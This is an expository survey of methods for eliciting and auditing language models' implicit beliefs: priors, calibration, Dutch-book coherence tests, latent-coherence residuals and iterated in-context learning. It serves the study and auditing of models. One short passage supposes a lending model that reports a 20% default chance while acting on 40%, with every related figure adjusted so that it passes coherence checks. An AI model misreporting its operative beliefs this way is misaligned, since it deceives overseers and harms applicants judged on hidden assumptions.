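# Eliciting and Auditing the Implicit Beliefs of Language Models Before High-Stakes Use

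## What it means for a model to act on an unstated belief

When asked how long a 40-year-old man will live, a language model will normally answer with a number, perhaps 76. The prompt gives his age but nothing about how long men live. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) use this case to ask whether such an estimate rests only on the prompt or also on background knowledge about typical lifespans. It must rest on both, because his age alone is consistent with his dying next week or reaching 100. The model's assumption about lifespans is an implicit belief because it shapes the answer but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

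Elicitation means identifying such assumptions. Some methods question the model, some infer its assumptions from its choices, and others look for them in the network's internal state. A pre-deployment audit would apply these methods systematically, and its results could affect whether the model is used for a given purpose at all. The stakes are higher in medicine, finance and law because an error there can lose someone a case or deny them a treatment or a loan. They are also higher because the evidence often does not single out one correct answer, as Chen, Jörke and colleagues observe of medicine and law in *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*. The answer then depends on an assumption, which a patient or borrower can hardly contest if nobody has written it down.

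### The same evidence under two priors

Probability theory has terms for the parts of the lifespan estimate. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, which here is how likely each lifespan is for a man we know nothing about. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis and d for the data, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h).

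Suppose, for simplicity, that every man dies at exactly 30, 60, 80 or 100. Zhu and Griffiths assume that we are equally likely to meet a man in any year of his life. The chance that he is 40 when we meet him is then 1 in 80 if he will live to 80, 1 in 60 if he will live to 60, and zero if he will die at 30.

| Lifespan | Prior | Likelihood of age 40 | Product | Posterior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
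| 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 1/60 | 0.0033 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 1/80 | 0.0075 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1/100 | 0.0010 | 0.08 |

The average lifespan under this posterior is about 76 years. If we swap two entries in the prior, so that 60 has probability 0.60 and 80 has 0.20, the average falls to about 67, even with the same evidence and likelihood. Nothing in the question accounts for this nine-year difference.

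The likelihood is also an unstated assumption. If the model treats the age as given, so that every man who reaches 40 fits the evidence equally well, the original prior gives about 78 instead of 76. A single answer therefore cannot reveal the prior, because different pairs of prior and likelihood can produce the same number. Elicitation methods address this by collecting many answers. Zhu and Griffiths, for instance, use each answer to generate the next question.

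### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that its developers adjust in training. They first train the model to predict existing text, and then to produce answers that people rate highly.

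The software draws tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely token. At 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Zhu and Griffiths kept the temperature at 1 because they wanted each answer to be a sample from the model's posterior, and a lower setting would have made the model look more certain than it was.

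The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, including any instructions and the conversation so far. Information there can change the model's answers without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give the example of a prompt that supplies the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before asking for Marie Curie's, which shows the model what sort of answer the user wants. They also cite work in which GPT-2, an early model, adapted to such examples much as a Bayesian reasoner would. Zhu and Griffiths's method depends on that resemblance, but the resemblance is not dependable, as the title of the paper by Chen and colleagues indicates.

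An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read outputs. An auditor with internal access can also read the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text) and alter them to see what changes. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep the weights private, so outsiders often have only black-box access. They still have one advantage over a psychologist. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can ask the model a question a thousand times without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

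### Four questions about one belief

Suppose an auditor finds that a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30%. Asking whether this belief is "good" could mean any of four questions, which may have different answers.

They may be asking whether the probability is accurate. A scoring rule measures this. One example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the patient has the disease and 0.09 if not.

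Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a model is calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease have the disease. A calibrated model can still be of little help. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model that gives every patient a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.1275. Another model gives half the patients a 5% chance and the other half 25%. If 25 patients in the first half and 125 in the second turn out to be ill, this model is equally well calibrated, but it has a better (lower) score of 0.1175 and shows a doctor which patients to test first.

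A model is coherent if its probabilities follow the rules of probability. If it gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, it should give a 70% chance of not having it, and it can't give a 40% chance of having both the disease and high blood pressure. Coherence is easy to test because checking it doesn't require the true answer, but for the same reason, coherent estimates can still be wrong. For example, a model whose prior had most men dying at 60 could give consistent but wrong estimates of pensions, insurance premiums and survival rates.

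A model may not act on the belief it reports. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, imagine a model that puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it does not, it is worth taking at any probability above one third, and at 60% it gains 0.8 points on average. So the reported 60% may not be what drives the choice. The elicited belief is what the model reports under a given elicitation method; the operative belief, if there is one, is the belief that best accounts for what the model does. The refusal doesn't prove that the two differ, because a choice also depends on how the model weighs the outcomes. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain odd behaviour around bets.

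A calibration curve shows how closely a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, but not whether the model acts on those probabilities. The curve may be enough for a model that only issues forecasts, but if a model approves loans, whether it acts on its stated probabilities matters at least as much.

### Does the word "belief" apply?

Interpretationist philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that what a system believes depends on how it behaves. In the version that Smolin and Wilder quote from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The system needs no particular internal mechanism. An observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because a man who picks up an umbrella gives evidence that he expects rain only if he also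 wants to stay dry.

In a newsletter on the psychology of language models, Wilder describes a range of possible agents. At one extreme, an agent's response to one situation gives no clue to its response to another, so it is useless to talk about its beliefs. At the other, every choice follows from a prior and a fixed set of preferences. To attribute beliefs to a system, Wilder argues, we must be able to predict its behaviour from beliefs that a roughly rational agent would hold in its position. A system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder encountered a mathematical version of this second problem, in which one number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the rule linking it to actions is flexible enough. They therefore required that a higher belief always make the matching action more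 likely. Under that restriction, a single number inferred for each case still predicted well how the strongest models would answer 16 different prompts.

A model may behave quite differently when a question is slightly reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the gravest threat to the claim that models have beliefs. They sketch two replies, and each creates a problem for auditors. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case findings from one conversation need not hold in the next. The second is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the shifting answers, and the model's outputs may not match its beliefs. In that case, direct questions are poor evidence of what the model believes.

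It matters in practice whose belief an audit measures. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates (the model as a whole, the model within one conversation, or a persona the model adopts) and note that the problem arises even for someone who treats beliefs as a useful fiction. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Which piece of reasoning preceded an answer explained about half the variation in the answers. A hospital that audits a model's first reaction but deploys it with long reasoning switched on may therefore have audited a different belief from the one the model acts on.

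Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find a model's stable beliefs from behaviour alone. With people, an experimenter can offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which they take. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also argued in 2024 that models have little behaviour to observe beyond producing text. This argument is weaker now that coding agents carry out long plans, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, though the goals come from the user. But the case for examining a model's internals does not depend on this argument. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four conditions for such a representation, each of which it can meet to varying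 degrees.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition applies to settled matters on which the training text should have led the model to the right answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. They would establish the method on known truths before extending it to systematic errors, so the condition can still serve an audit, whose purpose is largely to find false beliefs.

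Coherence requires that a method for reading a model's beliefs give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the method can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it must also be able to read the two joined by "and". Coherence can be checked even when the truth is unknown. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we can check that the model treats "the number is even or odd" as certain.

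Under uniformity, a decoding method that works for statements about the locations of cities should also work for statements about the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activations marking truth can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. A model might track truth in different ways for different kinds of statements, in which case an auditor with a new question would not know which activations to examine.

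An imagined experiment illustrates the condition Herrmann and Levinstein call use. A model has to advise someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter pushes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the advice changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, the model was using that state. If the advice stays the same, the state may carry information about umbrellas without affecting the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model meets all four of their conditions, and think talk of belief would not be very useful if none does.

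### What survives if the sceptic is right

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. The version published in 2024 discusses a simple question-answering program that correctly names Burundi as the country south of Rwanda. It argues that modeling "Burundi" as the likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is, because the program has no contact with the world and so cannot check its answer or revise it if it is wrong.

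Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from next-word prediction infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewards having offspring, and humans track truth because doing so helps them reproduce. This is a good reply to that argument, but a weaker one to the demand that a believer have contact with the world. Shanahan concedes that the concept of belief becomes more applicable once a model has tools, vision or a body. Many models now have at least tools.

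Other sceptics raise different objections. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions, but allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, find human-like terms often useful but worry that the assumptions behind them narrow what researchers try. Between the camps, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to models mean it literally, and that such states plausibly exist, though the evidence is so far inconclusive. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". A passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM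 Interlocutors* stipulates that quasi-beliefs are defined as interpretationists define beliefs, without claiming that they are real beliefs.

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) describes a speaker who replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then with "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability vectors", as the audience objects to each term. The new terms don't change the object of study, which is a set of probabilities to compare with decisions. Some readers objected in the comments that "belief" invites the public to think of a model as a person, and this concern is reasonable for an audit report that goes to a hospital board.

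Most of an audit is still useful if the sceptics are right. The gap between 67 and 76 is a difference in outputs, and a pension fund that planned on the lower figure would run short of money either way. An auditor can still score stated probabilities against outcomes, check whether they are consistent with one another, and see whether changing a word or a detail changes a recommendation. Sceptics also rely on such results. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a "robustness strategy", in which sceptics argue against attributing minds to models by showing that their humanlike behaviour fails to generalise. Rewording prompts is a natural way to test whether it does.

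It is harder to judge whether a model lied without attributing beliefs to it, because deception means knowingly misleading someone, and "knowingly" presupposes a belief. It is also harder to extrapolate from test results. If a model has a stable belief about lifespans, an auditor who has measured it can predict answers to questions that nobody has asked. Without such a belief, each result covers little more than the prompts behind it, so the auditor needs many more prompts. Smolin and Wilder's evidence supports extrapolation for the strongest models, where their predictions held for subjects and wordings left out of the fitting. They grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

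### Validity and completeness

A method is valid if it measures the belief the model acts on, rather than something the method itself produced. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a case that failed this standard. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes scored well, but the sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes were evidently detecting something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to add to a test, but properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners" are harder to rule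 out, because they match plain truth on nearly every settled fact a tester could use.

An audit is complete if it finds all the beliefs that matter for the intended use. An auditor could recover the model's prior over lifespans exactly and still miss its assumption that the man does not smoke, or that he lives in a rich country. Even careful work can miss beliefs this way. In each of their three settings, Smolin and Wilder chose the unknown beforehand: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game is the werewolf, or which of two experimental conditions will score higher. Their method can establish that a model's answers about kidney disease are consistent with one another, but it was not designed to discover what else the model assumes about the patient, such as whether she can afford the test or will come back for the result.

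## Asking for probabilities and checking that they agree with one another

The simplest way to find out what probability a model assigns to an event is to ask. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models questions such as how likely it was that a randomly chosen day in England in 2025 would be rainy, and told them to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

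It is safer to ask a model for a number than for a word such as "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds a mismatch between what models and people mean by such words, so even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could mislead a reader by its choice of hedge. It is also safer to ask each question in a new conversation. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that, for judgments about who performs surgery, the order of the questions substantially changed the posteriors that two models gave. A new conversation also keeps the model from deriving one answer from another. If it has just put the chance of default at 20%, it can get the chance of repayment by subtraction, and an auditor learns very little from the agreement between the two numbers.

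### A check that needs no answer key

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains the idea with a model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and, in another conversation, gives 0.5 to the event not happening. Each probability is treated as the price at which the model would buy a ticket that pays 1 if its event occurs. The two tickets cost 1.10 together and exactly one of them pays, so the model loses 0.10. We can work out this loss without knowing whether the event will happen.

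Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets at those probabilities that guarantees a profit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are. They ask the model for the probabilities of many overlapping events, such as a stock's return falling in one range or another, and compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. Betting a third of a unit on each part and a third against the whole earns about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

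Incoherence also makes probabilities less accurate. In the first example, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not. Zhu and Griffiths cite a general proof that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative closer to the truth. However, a careless correction can still leave the probabilities further from the truth than they were.

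### The identities of 2024

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of them long since superseded. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into sums that must equal zero. For rain (A) and cold (B), one such identity is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

because the first two terms count the cold, rainy days twice. Another is P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

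None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero, and the more the plus terms outnumbered the minus terms, the further the result was from zero.

One explanation is that something pulls every answer towards 0.5. In the account that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a judge draws N mental samples of an event whose underlying probability is θ and blends them with a prior centred on 0.5. If the prior has strength β, the average answer is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). Suppose N = 10 and β = 1, and the underlying probabilities are coherent, with 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A", and 0.5 for "A or B". The average answers are then 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, so the first two add up to 0.083 more than the third. The formula scales every probability by the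 same factor and then adds 0.083, and these additions cancel only when an identity adds as many probabilities as it subtracts.

The pattern alone doesn't establish this account. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a respondent who answered 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern. So would noise that corrupts the samples, as a rival account proposes.

### Summing over something the model must infer

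Frontier models now pass the easiest checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that the probabilities each of seven models gave to a complete set of alternatives typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Potash therefore set a harder test, in which the answer depends on a hidden fact that the model has to infer from records.

One item concerns whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it. Each source is either careful, and right 85% of the time, or careless, and right 55% of the time, and some have a track record that hints at which. The hidden fact, z, is whether one particular source is careful. In separate conversations the model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability of each kind of source, and the probability of closure given each kind. The law of total probability ties these together:

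P(X) = P(z) P(X | z) + P(not z) P(X | not z).

The correct answer for the plant is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Other items ask the model to diagnose a faulty machine from an inspection log, work out the effect of a treatment from a table of counts, or judge a claim with several linked parts. Potash replaced the names in those claims with invented ones so that no model could answer from memory. Many items come in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses only phrases such as "usually".

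The test compares the model's direct answer with the answer that its other numbers imply. For example, if a model gives P(z) = 0.7, P(X | z) = 0.8 and P(X | not z) = 0.3, then P(X) should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the model answers 0.72 when asked for P(X) directly, the two answers differ by seven percentage points. Potash measures this difference, the residual, in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a move from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%. The log-odds of 0.72 are 0.944 and those of 0.65 are 0.619, so the residual is about 0.33.

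A residual may reflect only the phrasing of the question, so Potash put some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). Residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 on one item average to zero, which suggests that the model's answers are unstable but not consistently contradictory. Residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 average to 0.3, a contradiction that rewording the question will not remove. To calculate the persistent residual, Potash squares each item's average, takes the mean over all items, subtracts a third of the variance between wordings and takes the square root. The subtraction is needed because three noisy numbers rarely average to exactly zero.

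Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. All figures below are in log-odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Wording noise | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.37 |
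| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted themselves by less than two percentage points on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5 by about six. Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent by mean residual, but they need different remedies. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging answers across several wordings would help. Gemini's vary about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a contradiction. The estimates of these persistent residuals rest on only 83 cases, so their intervals are wide, and Opus's estimate of zero does not show that it is more consistent than GPT.

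A fixed correction would not remove the persistent part of the disagreement, since that part varied from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the implied ones and Gemini's tended to be lower, but these tendencies accounted for little of the total disagreement.

Residuals were close to zero on the items about news sources, machine faults and treatments when every number was stated, because those items are in effect calculations. Verbal descriptions alone did not cause much trouble either, since six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on machine faults described in words. Most of the trouble came from claims with several linked parts. Even with every number given, Haiku's mean residual on these was 0.38 and Grok's was 0.23. With verbal evidence, Haiku's rose to 0.80 and Gemini's reached 0.64. A loan file or a medical history is more like these claims than like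 a calculation, so an audit that used only tidy numerical problems would overstate how coherent a model is in use.

Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. The two most coherent models wrote about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model, and found that answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

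### Does a large residual mean a wrong answer?

If larger residuals go with larger errors, an auditor can spot unreliable answers before anyone knows the outcome. In Potash's data they did for every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with residuals below 0.1.

Part of this link is arithmetic, as Potash acknowledges. The residual is the error of the direct answer minus the error of the implied one, so if the residual is 0.33, at least one of them is off by 0.16 or more. Potash does not calculate how much of the correlation this explains. As a rough benchmark, if the two errors were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, subtraction alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the residual and the direct answer's error. Haiku's 0.40 is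 barely above that, and GPT's 0.62 is well above it. Real errors are not independent, and some items are harder than others, so the benchmark can't show how much of any one model's correlation comes from subtraction. It does show that a correlation close to 0.37 is weak evidence of anything beyond subtraction.

The incoherence flag is still usable because arithmetic guarantees that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. On incoherent items, the less accurate answer was usually the direct one for Gemini, while for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the implied one. Replacing every direct answer with the implied one would be a mistake, because the implied answer was closer to the truth on only 39% to 49% of items, depending on the model.

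A small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy than a large one is of error. A model that takes "usually" to mean 95% when the word means 75% may make the same mistake in every answer, and the mistakes then cancel out in the residual. Even where the two routes agreed to within 0.1, direct answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly five to ten percentage points near 50%.

Andrews and Sarkar found a link between coherence and accuracy across models too. They ranked 15 models by guaranteed betting profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings largely agreed (a correlation of 0.91). But the profits differed by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so choosing the most coherent model would have improved consistency far more than accuracy.

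### Coherence when evidence arrives

The checks so far compare answers based on the same information. A model that advises a doctor must also change its estimate when a test result comes in. Suppose it puts the chance of kidney disease at 15%, and the chance of a positive test at 80% for patients with the disease and 20% for those without. After a positive test, Bayes' rule gives a chance of disease of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%. If the model reports 60%, its update is inconsistent with its own prior and likelihoods.

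According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen and colleagues ask a model for its prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses, multiply them, and measure how far the model's stated posterior is from the product. Chen and colleagues call this difference the information processing gap. The models' updates were nearly Bayesian when evidence was presented in some ways, but with other presentations the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb.

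Chen and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian rule of thumb often beat exact Bayesian updating on the task that the probabilities were meant to serve. Exact updating is only as good as the prior and likelihood it uses, and they conclude that the ones the models stated were wrong. In the kidney example, 60% might be closer to the truth than 41% if the model had underestimated how common the disease is among patients who get tested. Forcing Bayes' rule on an incoherent system may therefore replace a decent estimate with one based on a bad assumption. Potash's finding about implied answers is also relevant to anyone considering this fix. The gap between the model's answer and the Bayesian one is still useful to an auditor, because it shows that the assumptions a model states are not the ones behind its conclusion.

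Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but did drastically better with reasoning and the ability to run code. This is compatible with Potash's finding that the amount of reasoning made no difference, because all seven of Potash's models reasoned to some degree.

### How much of the incoherence comes from the question

Some recent models, called typed-decision models, return a probability instead of text. A developer specifies a question and its possible answers, and software acts on the probability, for instance by sending a case to a human when it is too low. Coherence matters in practice for these models because, without it, a system with a threshold may act differently depending on whether its designer asked if a claim is supported or if it is unsupported.

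In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared TypeSafe's Jev with an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had exactly three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. Finally, they asked which of the three labels was right.

Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeats would produce. Jev also gave each label slightly too high a probability, so its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

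For Qwen, the result depended on how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities. When they used the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", the sums were off by an average of 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write down its probabilities, the average error fell to 0.122, and the sums tended to be too high instead of too low. The weights and questions were identical, so at least part of the incoherence came from the method used to obtain the probabilities. An auditor who used only one method would have attributed that part to the model.

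Wording also affects Jev's answers. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event in these items, yet Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its violation of the negation rule. Li and colleagues had no neutral paraphrases for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the violation comes from faulty logic and how much from sensitivity to phrasing.

Andrews and Sarkar tested how the way questions are presented affects the coherence of an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. When the model was asked about 14 events one at a time, someone betting against its probabilities could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of 100 occasions. This was almost never possible when the model was asked about all 14 in one prompt. Jev, by contrast, was no more coherent when it got all of an item's questions at once. Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B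 less coherent, and the worst of them raised incoherence about tenfold. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" produced a significant increase. Randomness doesn't explain the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were the same on all five repeats.

These experiments cover one model and one subject, stock returns. Still, people chat to models about coffee and phone batteries, and related questions often come from different users who never see each other's answers. An audit should therefore ask its questions separately and include some unrelated chat in the prompts. Asking them together in one tidy prompt tests a different useful skill, reconciling numbers shown side by side.

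### Coherent but false, incoherent but stable

Perfect coherence is easy to achieve. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass every one of their checks without reading the case, by answering 1/3 whenever they asked about a single label and 2/3 whenever they asked about its complement.

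Coherence does not guarantee sincerity either. A lending model could refuse applicants as though their chance of default were 40%, but report a 20% chance of default and an 80% chance of repayment, and adjust every related figure to match. It would pass all the tests in this section, because they compare reports only with other reports. Researchers who use stated probabilities often explicitly set this problem aside. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how flattery distorts a model's probabilities, defines a model's beliefs as the estimates it gives and does not assume they match any internal state. Zhu and Griffiths assume truthful reporting when they link the models' answers to underlying probabilities.

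A failed test is easier to interpret in one respect, because no single probability distribution can match all the stated numbers. The auditor therefore can't take them all as the model's beliefs. But the model may still have stable beliefs. In Zhu and Griffiths's account, the underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 are coherent, and the reports are distorted only because they are pulled towards one half. If the model's decisions followed the underlying probabilities, it could behave consistently and sensibly even though its answers failed the test. Smolin and Wilder look for beliefs of this kind by inferring a probability from what a model does instead of using the one it states.

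A model can be sincere even when its probabilities are incoherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which checks on clinical cases whether a model's estimates average out correctly as details are added, notes that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. For example, a model might put the chance of heart disease at 35% and the chance of its absence at 75%, which add up to 110%. If it orders a further test whenever the first number exceeds 30%, it is still acting on the 35% it reported.

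## Recovering a prior from chains of repeated estimates

A model asked for its prior may not report the one it uses to make estimates. In iterated in-context learning, the auditor instead asks only for ordinary estimates, such as how long a man of a certain age will live, and uses each answer to set the next question. Under the right conditions, the answers eventually become random draws from the prior the model uses.

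Psychologists call this method iterated learning. They took it from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before, and have used it to find out what people assume about categories, causes and everyday quantities. Zhu and Griffiths adapted it to language models in the paper the lifespan example comes from.

### One chain on the lifespan question

In Zhu and Griffiths' example chain, the first question is about a random 20-year-old man, and the model answers that he will reach 65. Software then picks a random age between 1 and 65 and gets 51. The next prompt is about a 51-year-old man, and the model answers 78. The software then picks 32 at random from the ages between 1 and 78, and the model answers 89 for a 32-year-old. The next age, picked between 1 and 89, is 11, and the chain continues in the same way.

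Each answer mixes the prior with the evidence of one particular age. Redrawing the age every time, from a range that depends on the last answer, varies the evidence in exactly the proportions that make its influence cancel out. We can check this with the four possible lifespans and the original prior from the earlier example. Suppose a Bayesian model runs many chains, and the first age in each comes from a man who will die at 100. Its answers then have these probabilities:

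| | 30 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Second answer | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Third answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

By the third answer, every probability is within 0.01 of the prior, although the chains began with a lifespan that the prior makes rare.

### Why the chain ends at the prior

The procedure is a Gibbs sampler, a standard way to draw from the joint distribution of two unknowns by alternately drawing each one given the current value of the other. Here the unknowns are the lifespan h and the age d, with joint distribution p(d, h) = p(d | h) p(h).

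Suppose the current lifespan is a random draw from the prior. The software draws an age from p(d | h), so the age and lifespan together are a draw from the joint distribution. The model then replaces the lifespan with a new one from p(h | d), which is the correct conditional distribution. The new pair is therefore also a draw from the joint distribution, and the new lifespan, taken alone, is again a draw from the prior. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. The chain reaches the prior from any starting lifespan as long as every lifespan can eventually lead to every other, which holds here because a young age leaves all four lifespans possible. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved the general result for chains of Bayesian learners in 2007.

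The proof needs all of these assumptions:

- The model has one prior, which stays the same from question to question.
- It combines that prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule.
- It answers with a random draw from its posterior and not with its best guess.
- Its likelihood is the same as the one the analyst uses to generate the next question.
- The chain can move between all the hypotheses, and it runs for long enough.

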